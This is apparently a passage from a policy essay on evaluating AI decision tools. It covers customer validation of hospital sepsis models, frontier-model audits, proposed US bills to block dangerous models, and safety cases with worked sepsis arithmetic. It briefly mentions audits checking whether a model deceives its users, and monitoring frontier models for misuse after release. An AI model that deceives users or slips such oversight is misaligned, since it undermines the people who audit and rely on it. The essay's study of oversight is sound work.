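In health care, much of the outside testing published in 2025 and 2026 took place inside health systems that use the tools. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model at four of them, and at least two had installed it before the results came out. This is external validation by customers, which is not strictly third-party evaluation. It tests the tools on real patients, but the results come too late to inform the testing hospitals' own decisions to adopt them. Bodies such as NICE are more independent of buyers and sellers, but they mainly review other people's evidence and can conclude little about a product that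 nobody has studied.

The main public testers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have both tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. When developers did share confidential information, they could influence what the evaluators tested and whether the results were published. The developers' own reports sometimes left out the methods, or even the evaluator's name.

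Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, with access to confidential material. They grade audits on four levels, by how much an outsider can rely on the results. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They expect such audits to let a hospital or agency rely on a shared assessment instead of trying to judge a frontier model itself, and to bring more business to developers who pass.

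That is plausible for a buyer who wants a good model and lacks the staff to test one. But the support for it comes largely from other industries, and those comparisons often assume that buyers will avoid uncertified products. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing firm, to certify their goods if customers avoid goods without a certificate. It is unclear whether hospitals and agencies would avoid an unaudited model. The paper also has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems.

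An audit of a model is also a poor substitute for a test of the tool a hospital buys. The audit might show that the developer protects the model from theft and that the model seldom deceives its users, but it would not show how often a product built on the model omits a drug allergy from a patient's summary. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, but a hospital's contract may last for years.

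### Informing buyers and binding them

An evaluation meant to inform buyers works only if they read it and care about it. When something else depends on the result, such as permission to sell the tool or the price of insuring it, a tool that fails will disappear from the market or become more expensive even if buyers ignore the scores.

Insurance could give firms a reason to choose audited models even if they never read the audits. Suppose an insurer charges a firm $80,000 a year to cover an assistant built on an unaudited model, but $50,000 if the model has passed an audit. The firm saves $30,000 a year by choosing the audited model, and the insurer has a reason to read the audit carefully because it pays for the harm. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers currently exclude harm from AI, and that one proposed underwriting standard would give better terms to businesses that use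 audited models. But an insurer will only charge for errors that lead to claims. If a sepsis model misses a patient and nobody connects the death with the software, the premium won't reflect the error.

Audits may also appeal to buyers as protection from blame. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit would help an adopter show that it had taken reasonable care if something later went wrong. That protection may well influence more managers than the audit's findings. But if having any audit provides it, managers have little reason to care how strict the audit was, and developers have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also recommend looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, citing Enron as a warning. The problem could be acute with only a few large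 developers to audit, since an auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its income if one leaves over a bad report.

An evaluation's mistakes do more harm when tools are required to pass it. Suppose 80 of 100 tools are good enough to use, and a test fails 10% of those and 80% of the other 20. If tools must pass the test to be sold, it keeps 16 poor tools off the market, but also 8 good ones. If the test only informed buyers and changed one purchase in 25, its correct and incorrect results would both have little effect. An evaluator who wants a test to become compulsory therefore needs stronger evidence that it measures the right thing.

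The latest American commitments on auditing are not binding in this sense. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are also due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory as well as independent, because voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

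### The bills that would let the government block models

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test | What would bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|
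| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability when models harm third parties through unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

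The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The bill's outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months, so they would apply from July 2028 if the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

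The government may not need a new law to shut down a model. The office of Rep. Lieu, who is sponsoring a bill on shutting down AI systems, says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Such a shutdown withdraws a model from all customers at once, regardless of how accurate they thought it was.

These proposals would have little direct effect on most decision aids. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Training a hospital's sepsis score takes a tiny fraction of that. A language-model assistant for doctors might be built on a model that the government had evaluated, but an evaluation for dangerous abilities would not show whether the assistant gives good advice about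 chest pain.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has long required safety cases in the defence, nuclear and rail industries. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) notes that two NHS standards also require them for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy the software. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

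*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common format that separates claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is what the author wants the reader to accept, the evidence is what somebody measured or recorded, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Take an invented hospital with 20,000 adult stays a year, of which 800 involve sepsis. Staff recognise 560 of those cases promptly and 240 late. The hospital wants a risk score whose alarms prompt nurses to re-examine a patient. The main claim is that using the score in this way on its adult wards is acceptably safe. Three smaller claims support it:

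| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The score finds patients whom staff would recognise late | In a test on past patients, it raised an alarm for 96 of the 240 |
| Staff can cope with the false alarms | In the same test, it raised 2,400 alarms a year, or six or seven a day, and 480 were correct |
| A patient without an alarm gets the same care as before | Hospital policy tells nurses to continue their usual checks |

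The argument is that patients are safer overall if some get treatment sooner, the extra work is small and nobody's care gets worse. The evidence for the third claim is much weaker than for the other two because it is a policy, not a record of what nurses do. If nurses begin to treat the absence of an alarm as reassurance and miss 100 cases they would have caught, the hospital loses more than the 96 it gained, even though the score is as accurate as before. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds this weakness in existing templates for diagnostic AI, which concentrate on the software and do not fully cover how clinicians interact with it.

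Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this kind of work for a real system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazards, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and counted how often doctors' recorded decisions and the software's recommendations were hazardous across 984,269 decision points in intensive care. Doctors' decisions were hazardous 21,489 times and the software's recommendations 20,079 times. After the team retrained the software with a penalty for hazardous choices, its total fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

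The method turns a vague aim into something that can be counted, but the evidence is limited. The team penalised four hazards in retraining and then counted the same four in the same data, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. That improvement tells us little about hazards that nobody listed. Doctors may also have had good reasons for some of their decisions, even if the records do not show them. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and they never meant the original system to be used on patients as it stood.

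Checking which measurements a model relies on can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes a simulated example in which a sepsis model gave too much weight to age and white-cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a sign of poor circulation. This suggested that the model might miss unusual cases, and the risk went into the hazard log that accompanies an NHS safety case.

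### What a safety case assumes about its buyers

*Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on a benefit of writing a safety case, which is that it brings hidden assumptions into view. Many of those assumptions concern software and patients. A developer who sells a risk score to hundreds of hospitals may also be assuming a good deal about the hospitals:

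| Assumption | Findings that weaken it |
|---|---|
| They will buy the tool only for the use that somebody tested | Several English networks wanted chest X-ray software for patients outside the group NICE had considered, and US hospitals with AI from their record supplier used AI for more purposes |
| They will check it on their own patients | Only 41% of independent US hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy in 2024 |
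| They will notice if it gets worse | Many English trusts struggled to collect data on their services, and a missed sepsis case looks like any other |
| They will withdraw it if it performs badly | Michigan's university hospital resumed alerts from Epic's first model, and over 100 organisations still ran that model in August 2025 |

The findings weaken some of these assumptions more than others. Hospitals that belong to a system test their models far more often than independent hospitals do, so a developer who sells only to large systems can make the second assumption with some confidence. The fourth assumption looks weakest, because institutions often kept a tool even when they knew its results were poor.

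A safety case can also be weak even when each of its assumptions is likely to hold. If each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of holding at a given hospital, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) attempts to state how much confidence one type of case deserves. Any such estimate has to include doubts about the adopters as well as the model.

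The size of the potential harm also depends on these assumptions. The invented hospital has about 67 sepsis cases a month, and the score raises an alarm for 40 of them. Suppose a change in the patients or the laboratory cuts that to 30. If the hospital notices and fixes the problem within two months, as the developer's case assumes, the score misses 20 extra cases. If the hospital takes three years, it misses 360. Staff will catch many of those patients themselves, but the developer's estimate of the harm is still too low by a factor of 18, even if every published accuracy figure was right at the time of sale.

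### Rewriting the case

The remedy is to turn each assumption into a claim that needs its own evidence. For the invented hospital, the revised case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The score runs only where it has been tested | The supplier has disabled it outside adult wards, and its logs confirm this |
| It works on this hospital's patients | Results of a silent run, judged against limits that the hospital wrote down beforehand |
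| Nurses still check patients without alarms | Records of routine checks before and after the launch |
| The hospital will notice a decline | A named doctor compares each month's sepsis cases with the alarms |
| The hospital will act on a decline | A signed duty to switch the score off, or to publish reasons for keeping it, and a contract that permits this |

The monthly comparison has to start from the sepsis cases so that it includes those the score missed. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the score has caught 32 or fewer of the month's 67 cases. If the score still catches 60% of cases, the hospital will investigate needlessly, by chance, about once every three years. If the score now catches only 45%, the hospital has about a 70% chance of detecting the decline in the first month and a more than 90% chance within two months. A hospital with eight sepsis cases a month would need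 more than eight months to collect 67. Its safety case should disclose this delay and perhaps rely on pooled results from similar hospitals.

The duty should let a hospital keep a tool that performs worse than expected, because patients at MetroHealth got antibiotics sooner even with Epic's weak first model. If the hospital switches the tool off, it needs a plan for what nurses will do without the alarms.

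A supplier could take on some of these duties. If Epic had committed to retiring its first model within a year of releasing the second, patients' safety would have depended less on whether more than 100 organisations each found time to switch versions.

Deploying an AI decision aid carefully takes a lot of work. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how an innovation group at one health system spent over two years preparing a sepsis tool called Sepsis Watch, which went live in November 2018, and sets out eight steps for others to follow. Few small hospitals could do this for every product they adopt. If a developer's safety case assumes this work, it won't apply to hospitals that can't do it. The developer should therefore sell only to hospitals that can, or do more of the work for its customers.

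### Where buyers matter less

Many safety cases for frontier models concern catastrophes, and some of these do not depend on buyers. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes safety cases as arguments that a system in a specific setting is unlikely to cause a catastrophic outcome. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not do the harmful thing, such as help with a serious cyberattack, even if somebody tried to make it. That claim does not depend on whether a customer chose the model for its accuracy, its price or its place in an office software package, so evidence about how hospitals buy sepsis scores is irrelevant to it.

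The reply gets weaker as models become more capable. If the Commerce Department was right about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, Anthropic could no longer argue that they were unable to help an attacker, and would have to rely on safeguards and on monitoring after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do much of this without its customers' help, by watching for misuse and cutting off accounts. It has far less control over a model whose parameters anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies. A safety case for that kind of model has to cover the behaviour of whoever runs it, much as a safety case for a risk score has to cover how the hospital uses it.

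Evaluations can also do good without changing any purchases. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then fixed them. Such fixes reach every customer. In the invented market of 1,000 hospitals, an evaluation that changed about 4% of purchases would help about 38 hospitals. If it also had a 20% chance of persuading the developer to improve the tool for everyone, that alone would help 200 hospitals on average. Courts, regulators, and patients or claimants who want to challenge a decision can also use the results. An evaluator who expects most of the benefit to come from developers' fixes should get the findings to the developer early and spend less effort on rankings for buyers.

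A minimum standard for approval protects patients even if hospitals ignore how far a tool exceeds it. But approval usually applies to a particular version and use of a tool at a particular time. Approval alone cannot stop a hospital from using the tool on patients it was not approved for, or show that the tool has since got worse. To withdraw approval from a tool that has got worse, the regulator needs to know which cases the tool missed, and that information is in the hospitals' records.
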